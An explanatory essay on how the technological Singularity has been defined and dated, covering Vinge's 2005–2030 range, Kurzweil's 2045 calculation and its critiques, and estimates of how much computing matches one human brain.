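# Defining and dating the technological Singularity

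## What is the Singularity, and what would give it dates?

The technological Singularity is a proposed change in which machine intelligence makes progress too fast for people to follow or predict. Mathematicians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and a later mathematician and science fiction writer named it. Some people hope for it and others dread it. Many give it a year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long given 2045, and in 2026 several leaders of technology companies announced that it had already begun. People who make such claims assume that the Singularity can be dated, which may be true only under some definitions. Even a definition that gives a single date may not give a period with a first and last year.

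### Where the idea comes from

The earliest use of the word that later writers cite is in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). In one sentence of this long memoir, Ulam recalled a conversation with the mathematician, a friend of 25 years, about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that humanity seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave no year and no cause beyond technology in general. Later writers credit von Neumann with the word, but Ulam did not make clear which of the two men chose it.

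The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a cause for the Singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first step follows from the definition, but an explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough. The definition doesn't determine how large the gains would be or how long each round would take. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

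Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, combined Ulam's word with the cause Good had proposed. In a 2001 interview, excerpted under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Part of his evidence was that fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, they had to put a nuclear war in between.

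Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers by themselves, large networks of computers and their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to mean ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it people would only get more new technology than they could absorb. The difference matters for dating because a superhuman mind could appear in a different year, or even a different century, from the one in which ordinary technology outruns people's understanding.

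### Vinge's range of years

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because AI enthusiasts had already been promising results "within thirty years" for three decades.

Vinge based his range largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for several decades. He expected software to develop slowly, with many false starts, so machine minds would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines disagreed about how close computers were to matching the brain. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain in ten to forty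 years. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is very nearly Vinge's range. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than biologists generally believe, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this second minority was right, the Singularity might never come.

Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 because he was unsure when the Singularity would happen, not because he expected it to take 25 years. Throughout the essay he called it an "event" and a "point", and he expected it to go faster than any earlier technical revolution. When he tried to picture the aftermath, he thought of the world a month or two later, or a day or two. Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that he stood by the same dates, and 2030 is still four years away.

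Vinge came to treat the duration of the transition as an open question. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Any remaining historians could date a hard takeoff to within a week, with little need for careful criteria. Vinge thought people might well disagree about exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended.

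### Meanings that later writers mix

By 2009 the word "Singularity" had spread so widely that Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to sort its uses. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), he counted nine meanings and found that most discussion centers on three.

Accelerating change is the broadest of them. In this view, technology grows exponentially or faster, the economy and society change with it, and none of this requires a thinking machine. Supporters point to long historical series such as the falling cost of computing.

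An intelligence explosion is the loop Good described, in which smarter systems build still smarter ones. This definition is based on a mechanism, so a date would have to mark when the loop begins to sustain itself.

The third meaning is a limit to prediction. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, trace the argument for this limit to Vinge. They summarise it as saying that predicting an agent requires being at least as smart as that agent, so people can no longer foresee what comes next once minds smarter than ours do the inventing. The limit depends on both the forecasters and the machines, so a better forecaster might place it later.

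One of these definitions can be met without the others. Technology could accelerate for another century without any machine that designs its successor. Or machines could begin designing their successors while economists still forecast the effects fairly well, which would count as a Singularity if the term means an intelligence explosion but not if it means a limit to prediction. According to *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and argued that many of the definitions contradict each other. Kurzweil extends his curves unchanged past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which fits badly with Good's sudden upswing and worse with Vinge's claim that nobody can see beyond that point. Danaylov's own collection begins with an editor's worry about a mechanical calculator in 1847, and its seventeenth entry invites readers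 to write their own definition.

Of Sandberg's remaining meanings, the inflexion point best shows how much the choice of definition can change the date. Growth that follows an S-shaped curve speeds up at first, then slows and levels off, and the inflexion point is where the slowing begins. Sandberg cites a study in which D. J. LePoire fitted such curves to the history of physics and found the midpoint in 1925, so by this definition the Singularity in physics happened about a century ago.

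Sandberg also noted that writers disagree about whether the word means a point, a process or a long historical trend, which directly affects how the Singularity can be dated. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, call it "an event or phase", and Kurzweil defines it as a future period.

### Two kinds of growth

Most attempts to date the Singularity start from a curve. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the number of arithmetic steps on decimal numbers that a machine carries out each second. The doubling time of a quantity is how long it takes to become twice as large.

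Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every eight years reaches 2 in year 8, 4 in year 16 and 8 in year 24. It eventually gets very large, but it is finite in every year, and no year is special because the quantity doubles over the next eight years whichever year one starts from. To get a date from such a curve, one has to choose a threshold on other grounds.

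The date then depends heavily on the threshold. In the dispute at the 1992 workshop, the smaller gap, a factor of a thousand, would take about ten doublings to close, and the larger, a factor of ten billion, would take about 33. If computing speed doubled every eighteen months in both cases, machines would match the brain around 2007 with the smaller gap and around 2042 with the larger.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose a quantity again starts at 1 and first doubles in eight years, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. It reaches 2 in year 8, 4 in year 12, 8 in year 14 and 16 in year 15. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to only 16 years, so the formula goes to infinity at year 16. Hyperbolic growth has attracted people who want to date the Singularity because its formula implies a specific date.

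Real quantities do not become infinite, and hardly anyone believes that progress will. Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models with those in the theory of gravity, where they mark the limit of the theory's usefulness. By this comparison, an infinity in a growth formula would suggest that another kind of growth takes over, or that a factor missing from the formula begins to matter. The name doesn't depend on infinity either. In his 2005 talk, Vinge explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, whether or not anything becomes infinite, and that in physics the rules change there. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2016), grants that a rapid rise of machine intelligence might not be a singularity in the strict sense, but thinks it is similar enough for the name to be fair.

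### What a dated period needs

When a pan of water is heated on a stove at sea level, its temperature climbs to 100°C and then stays there while the heat turns the water to steam. Once the liquid is gone, the temperature of the steam can rise again. Boiling is a period in the full sense because it has a quantity to measure, a value that marks the start, a condition that marks the end, and a reason to treat the time in between as different from the time before and after.

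A cook can time to the second how long the same water takes to warm from 40°C to 60°C, but those two temperatures are arbitrary. The water does nothing between them that it wasn't already doing at 35°C, and another cook might prefer to use 45°C and 70°C.

To have dates, the Singularity must be a distinct change, like water boiling, rather than a gradual one, like water warming. Dating it requires a measured quantity, such as computing speed, economic output or the range of tasks machines can do, with one threshold for the start and another for the end. It also requires a reason why the years between them differ in kind from those before and after. Otherwise the period is just part of a longer trend. Vinge's 1993 account meets this last requirement well, since minds other than human ones would be driving progress, but it does poorly on the others. He proposed no measure of greater-than-human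 intelligence, and he described a new era without saying what would mark the end of the transition to it.

The thresholds should also be set before anyone looks at the data. Sandberg warns that people who draw a trend through historical turning points can, knowingly or not, pick the points to fit what they expect. Choosing a start date after looking at which recent year felt momentous carries the same risk.

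### Whether anyone would notice the start

Some criteria could be applied as the Singularity begins. If the start were defined as a certain number of FLOP/s, engineers could test a new machine and announce the result the same day. An inflexion point can be identified only in hindsight, once growth has been slowing for a while. Hyperbolic growth is nearly as hard to recognise at the time. In year 8 of the series above, an observer has seen one doubling, exactly as in the exponential series. By year 12 the second doubling has taken half as long, but this might be chance. The pattern is fairly clear by year 14, two years before the formula reaches infinity.

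An intelligence explosion might be detectable earlier. Sandberg found that growth models become explosive with even slightly increasing returns, meaning that each gain makes the next one easier by more than a proportionate amount, so he suggested watching for such feedback loops. But he also discussed how onlookers could misjudge the timing, because people are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own. A machine that improves at a constant rate can seem to stand still for years, then pass through the narrow range of human ability and exceed it. Witnesses would report a sudden break, and a start date based on their surprise would fall in a year when the machine's rate of improvement had not changed.

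Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only adjusting a few parameters. He did list symptoms that should appear beforehand, but gave no threshold for either of the first two. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He estimated that this delay had fallen from decades to eighteen months, though he admitted that the change might just be his own imagination failing with age. He also predicted that the idea of the Singularity would itself become commonplace as the event drew near. However, talk of the Singularity would be just as common during a period of excitement that led to nothing of the kind.

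## How did Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2045?

Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by projecting how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy and picking the year when that amount would pass a level he considered profound. Vinge had given a range of years but no measurable quantity.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so ...", and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. His other descriptions from the same year don't all describe a period. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he called machines with human-level intelligence "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which would come when technical progress became too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow. Elsewhere in *The Singularity Is Near*, he called it the culmination of a merger between people and their technology.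 Since a culmination comes at the end of something, 2045 could be the first year of a new period or the last year of an old one.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast depends on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He holds that technology, like biological evolution, advances exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. For example, engineers design new computers on existing ones. He estimated that the general rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that information technology advances much faster, with its price-performance (how much computing a dollar buys) doubling about every year. At that pace, price-performance grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty.

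Kurzweil accepts that any single technology can improve only so far. By his count, computing had already gone through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When one kind reached its limits, another replaced it, and he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. His law is therefore a generalisation from history, and it will continue to hold only if engineers keep finding a successor in time.

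Kurzweil also argued that growth is often "double" exponential, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. The doubling time then shrinks, as it does in hyperbolic growth, but so slowly that the doubling times never add up to a finite total. The formula therefore gives a finite value in every year. In the book's epilogue, Kurzweil wrote that neither computation nor memory nor any other measurable attribute becomes infinite, and he estimated that the whole universe could support only about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Because the growth never becomes infinite, he had to choose a threshold to date the Singularity.

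### The calculation

Kurzweil measured computing in calculations per second (cps), a looser unit than FLOP/s. Estimates based on simulations of particular brain regions put one human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ cps, and he used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He rounded the world's population up to ten billion (10¹⁰), which gave 10²⁶ cps for all living human brains combined.

He then estimated how much computing the world would produce each year. In 2005 the world spent about $100 billion on computing, and he expected annual spending to reach $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so multiplying the computing that $1,000 buys by a billion gives a year's output.

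| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| World spending in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computing in a year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| Multiple of all living brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

For the early 2030s, Kurzweil gave a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ calculations per second. The upper end allowed for specialised chips and the use of idle machines over the internet. He set the Singularity at 2045 because, on these figures, each year's new machines would by then be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence.

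The forecasting project AI Impacts reconstructed this argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found several gaps. One is that Kurzweil compares the machines produced in a single year with all the brains alive, when he should count all the machines in use. AI Impacts concedes that this makes little difference if hardware lasts only a few years. It matters even less if computing doubles every six months, because each year's output is then four times the previous year's, and the older machines together add only a third to the newest year's total.

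Software is a bigger gap. Kurzweil agreed that intelligence requires more than fast hardware, and he expected researchers to learn the rest by reverse engineering the brain. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this understanding in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. He showed that brain scans and databases were growing exponentially, but not how much growth reverse engineering the brain would require.

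### Why he rejected the early 2030s

On this calculation, machines match humanity's capacity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil thought they would then be more powerful than people, because machines share skills, remember accurately and always run at full speed. But he did not call this the Singularity, because it would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He judged that a billionfold expansion would be profound, and gave no further argument for the number.

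AI Impacts could not see why the events of the early 2030s would not disrupt human life when those of the mid-2040s would. They suggested that a billion might make more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published on the twentieth anniversary of the book, similarly objects that Kurzweil never explains why the milestone is a billion instead of a million or a trillion.

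The billionfold threshold may come from pricing computing in units of $1,000. Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps in the mid-2040s, exactly his figure for all living human brains. The threshold is therefore reached when $1,000 of computing matches all human brains, and the billion is the number of $1,000 purchases in a trillion dollars. If he had asked when one dollar would buy as much, the same reasoning would have given a trillionfold threshold and a later date. A thousand dollars was a familiar price for a personal computer in 2005, but that has no bearing on how much machines disrupt human life.

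Kurzweil's best defence is that when computing grows fast enough, errors in his estimates hardly change the date. He calculated that if he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one. If computing doubles every six months, replacing his billionfold threshold with a millionfold one moves the date from 2045 to around 2040, and a trillionfold one moves it to around 2050. If computing doubles more slowly, the choice of threshold affects the date much more.

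### How fast computing became cheaper

The two prices in the calculation differ by a factor of 10⁹, or about 30 doublings. From the early 2030s to the mid-2040s is 15 years at most, so the price-performance of computing would have to double every six months. That is twice as fast as the rate Kurzweil reported in 2005. It is also faster than the doubling every ten months implied by his interview with the Computer History Museum (2013), in which he expected computers to become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. The 2045 date holds only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

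Past growth gave some reason to expect this. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who estimated how much information all the world's machines could process. The total grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven years to 2007. The doubling time fell from about sixteen months to thirteen and then twelve. If that acceleration had continued, annual output would have reached 10³⁵ cps by the mid-2040s.

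Computing prices have not fallen that fast. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one about every 16 months, which is also the rate he now gives. Doubling every year would have produced an increase of about 260,000 times. He also reports a 1.6-trillion-fold gain since 1959, an average of 19 months per doubling. On his own data, the doubling time has shortened slightly over six decades but is still far longer than six months.

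Computing power per dollar is also lower than he projected. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ cps in 2023, but Kurzweil's own data put the real figure about a hundred times lower. His data use the best machine available at each date and end with a Google chip built for AI. In 2005 he had treated specialised chips as a possible thousandfold improvement on top of the trend, so the 2023 figure falls short even with some of that improvement included.

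Suppose that $1,000 bought 10¹⁴ cps in 2023 and that this continues to double every sixteen months. It would reach 10¹⁷ cps around 2036, only a few years later than Kurzweil expected, but it would not reach 10²⁶ until around 2076. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would require an average doubling time of less than seven months from 2023 onwards. If the world spent $10 trillion a year instead of $1 trillion, the billionfold threshold would arrive only a little over four years sooner. *Halfway to the Singularity* is more pessimistic, giving 10¹⁹ cps as the most that $1,000 might buy in 2045 and 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ as much more likely.

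Slower growth also weakens Kurzweil's defence of his threshold. With a doubling time of sixteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about thirteen years. A millionfold threshold would then put the Singularity around 2063 and a trillionfold one around 2089. These dates are 26 years apart, compared with ten years under his assumptions.

### What changed in 2024

In the newer book, Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means that judges who exchange text messages with it can't tell it from a person. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than the usual ones. He also still expects the Singularity around 2045, but he now uses the word for an event in which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

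The size of the predicted change also differs. In 2005 the billion-fold figure compared the machine intelligence produced in one year with that of the whole human race. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as predicting that by 2045 people will multiply their own effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. In the 2024 book he expects people to extend their minds "millions-fold" by the same year. If he had calculated the date from the size of the expansion, a change from a billion to millions should have moved it. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that he still stresses the price trend in the new book but no longer makes numerical forecasts from it.

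Kurzweil's two price points for computing are also a poor guide to when people will merge with machines. Cheap computing may help researchers design a brain implant, but they also have to connect it safely to living tissue, and people have to want one. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes the necessary device as an interface with millions or tens of millions of channels.

Kurzweil writes that the world has kept on schedule, and he has a good case for machine ability. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060. Forecasts on the website Metaculus hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was drafting the book, matched his date of 2029 by May 2022, and later moved to as early as 2026. But this progress did not come about as he had predicted. In 2005 he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and thought AI designers would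 draw on them. Researchers instead got most of their results by training neural networks with many layers on very large numbers of examples. His date for human-level AI may turn out right even though the hardware trend he used to arrive at 2045 has fallen behind schedule.

His record on other dates is mixed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that volunteers from LessWrong gave him lower scores. Of 172 predictions he had made in 1999 for the following ten years, they judged 42 per cent true and 46 per cent false. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false. Many of the predictions that had failed in the first review had come true by the second, so Kurzweil was often right about what would happen but expected it too early, a weakness that matters for a forecast whose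 main claim is a year.

### Whether 2045 dates a period

Kurzweil meets two of the requirements for a dated period. He named a quantity that other people can measure, and he published his threshold forty years ahead, so he can't have fitted it to events afterwards. Critics can show that prices have fallen too slowly, which they couldn't do if he had been vague.

Kurzweil did not set a second threshold. In 2005 he wrote that humanity was in the early stages of the transition and that the trends were beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. In 2024 he wrote that the steep part had begun in the early 2020s. He thus moved the knee by more than fifteen years, so it can't be used to date the start of the transition.

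Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. He expects the passing of the Turing test to bring humanity into the fifth, in which people merge with machines. That epoch lasts until intelligence spreads through the universe, for which the book's opening chapters give no date. Kurzweil treats human-level AI as a precursor and does not define a transition period from 2029 to 2045, although someone could use his milestones to do so, with the test at the beginning and the merger at the end.

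The remaining requirement is a reason why the years in question differ in kind from those around them. The 2005 calculation provides none, because a billionfold output differs from a millionfold output only in amount. Merging with machines would be a difference in kind, but it would make the Singularity depend on the observer. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the changes would appear to unenhanced humans to rupture history, and in 2024 he added that people would enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. If he is right, those who merge could keep following progress that everyone else had lost track of, and the two groups might not agree that a Singularity had taken place.

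## How much computing equals one human brain?

Kurzweil's date depends on his figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one human brain. Other estimates of brain equivalence, the amount of computing said to match one human brain, run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Anyone who dates the start of the transition period to the year machines match the brain has to choose an estimate. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how neurons work, and partly because they use "brain equivalence" to mean several different quantities.

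### Three quantities with one name

The answer depends on what is being measured. One measure is the computing a machine needs to do what people do, such as writing a program from a description or reviewing a scientific paper, using any method. Another is the computing needed to simulate the brain's parts as they change, which depends on how small the simulated parts are. A third is the computing the brain tissue itself performs, whether or not anyone ever builds a machine to match it.

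Simulating a brain as it does a task can take vastly more computing than doing the task directly. A person who multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper uses a good part of the brain for several minutes, while a pocket calculator gets the answer at once with a simple circuit.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river that already has a bridge. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is certainly enough, though a better design might need fewer. If it is steel, no number of bricks is "equivalent" to it until someone specifies what the new bridge must do. One of the more than thirty experts Carlsmith consulted, the computer scientist Paul Christiano, expected the brain's methods to be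 close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks. For those tasks, a count of the brain's computations would also be a good guide to how much computing a machine needs.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists know roughly what the retina does, and engineers have written robot vision programs that do something similar. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina processes about ten images per second, so a computer would need to run 10⁹ instructions per second to match it. Moravec took the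 brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last step is the weakest, because Moravec could have measured size differently. He compared volumes, but the same chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 10¹² instructions per second. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec had earlier scaled by neuron count and got 10¹³. Carlsmith gave estimates of this kind less weight than other kinds, because he was unsure how much computing it takes to replicate everything the retina does, and because the rest of the brain may work differently.

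Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second comes to 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. His figure is therefore an estimate of the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks, rather than to simulate its neurons.

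Scaling up from other abilities gives similar results. Carlsmith reports that one of Kurzweil's figures came from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The simulation needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which makes 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. Eric Drexler (2019) also concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, based on the computing used by AI systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate. Kurzweil's figure rose to 10¹⁹ when he estimated what it would take to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce someone's personality, allowing a thousand calculations for every signal between neurons.

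### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith relied most on a count of the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes along a fibre that ends in synapses, the junctions where signals cross to other neurons. Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the average number of spikes that reach each one per second gives the total number of signals per second. Multiplying that total by the number of floating-point operations needed to represent the effect of one spike at a synapse gives a figure in FLOP/s.

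| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Neurons fire less often on average than many earlier writers assumed. A neuron can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates used about that rate as the average. But firing uses energy, and Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

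The number of operations per spike is harder to settle. In the low case, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes a single addition. In reality, the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 operations for this. Carlsmith's figure of 100 covers those 40 and leaves some room for processes that Sarpeshkar might have missed.

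A working model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith compared several ways to do this, assuming 10¹¹ neurons. The crudest takes one operation per neuron every ten milliseconds, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane, takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought this last model was more detailed than the brain's tasks require. He expected learning, which changes the strength of synapses, to add at most 1 to 100 operations per spike. He thought most other chemical signals were too slow or too infrequent to add much. Since none of these additions is much larger than the estimate for synapses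 alone, his overall range stayed at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. This leaves room for a substantial chance that the answer lies in the millionfold range between the two. He presented these numbers as personal judgements. He is not a neuroscientist, the field has no consensus, and he suspected that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

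Like Kurzweil's forecast, these figures assume the right software, which may take far more computing to create than to run. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

### The case for much higher figures

Synapse counting assumes that a neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that this picture had been reasonable a few decades earlier but was out of date. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which amplify signals on neighbouring branches before they reach the cell body. Dettmers therefore compared a neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network widely used to recognise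 images. He estimated that the whole brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times Kurzweil's figure. He considered this a lower bound because it leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cell, and he concluded that a Singularity was unlikely this century.

Some of Dettmers's starting figures contradict each other. He gives the adult brain 86 billion neurons and about 10 trillion synapses, or little more than a hundred synapses per neuron, but he also says the average neuron has between 5,000 and 25,000, depending on the region. He attributes almost all of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, but almost all of its important functions to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. He thought that the cerebrum depends on the cerebellum's results. If it depends on them only a little, a small fraction of 10²¹ FLOP/s could be enough for a machine to do most of what people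 do.

Carlsmith found more direct evidence for high figures in a 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. They succeeded with a network of seven layers, each 128 channels wide. Carlsmith calculated that this network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond of the neuron's activity. At two operations per step, that is 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2×10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Most of the difficulty comes from one kind of receptor. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed its effect, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

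The experiment showed that a network of this size is sufficient, but a smaller one might also work. Beniaguev and colleagues called their result an upper bound and published data to help others look for smaller networks. A much rougher imitation of neurons may also be enough. Carlsmith guessed that in many cases only a neuron's firing rate matters, so predicting every spike to the millisecond would be unnecessary.

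Predicting a system can also take far more computing than the system itself could be used to do. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, whose path may take a supercomputer to predict, though nobody could use the hurricane as one. To test whether neurons are different, Beniaguev and colleagues suggested teaching a living cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith would count success as very strong evidence for the high figures, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

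Another reply, from the AI researcher Dario Amodei, is based on the shape of dendrites. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 operations, and calculating the neuron's response to the total might take another 10, which makes 1,010. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs first, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these intermediate steps than there are inputs, so the number of operations can rise by a factor of 11 at most. However, this limit applies to models that recalculate every input at each time step. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive, and compared with that, recalculating every branch each millisecond could still add a factor of 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest uncertainty in how much computing it takes to calculate when neurons fire.

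Experts disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has worked in a few cases and want evidence that more detail is needed, while others start with all the known biology and want evidence that any of it can be left out. Neither side can prove its case with present methods. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated computer chip, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out how the chip processes information. Techniques that can't explain a chip engineers designed are unlikely to reveal which details of a neuron matter.

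### Counting communication

Computers often spend more time moving information than doing arithmetic, so a fair comparison with the brain might count communication instead. AI Impacts (2015) estimated the brain's communication at 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). TEPS is the number of links between points in a network that a machine follows each second, and in the brain each spike crossing a synapse counts as one. The few computers in the AI Impacts comparison achieved about 1.7×10⁹ TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. According to Carlsmith, a computer with the same ratio would need about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain's communication.

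This estimate depends on synapse counting more than it appears to. AI Impacts' figure for the brain equals its estimate of 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses multiplied by its estimate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. The main difference is the conversion to FLOP/s, which works out to about 600 operations per spike, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. That ratio comes from how engineers happen to balance their machines, and it might be very different in a computer designed to run a brain-like program.

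### The limit set by energy

The brain's energy supply puts a physical limit on how much computing it can do. Under Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith quotes a 2016 calculation in which Sandberg got 1.6×10²² bits per second, using a minimum of 1.3×10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half the value at body temperature.

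A limit on erased bits doesn't automatically limit FLOP/s. An ordinary processor erases many bits in a single floating-point operation, and the limit wouldn't apply to a machine that never erased any. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more computing than this method allows, though he did not consider the method conclusive.

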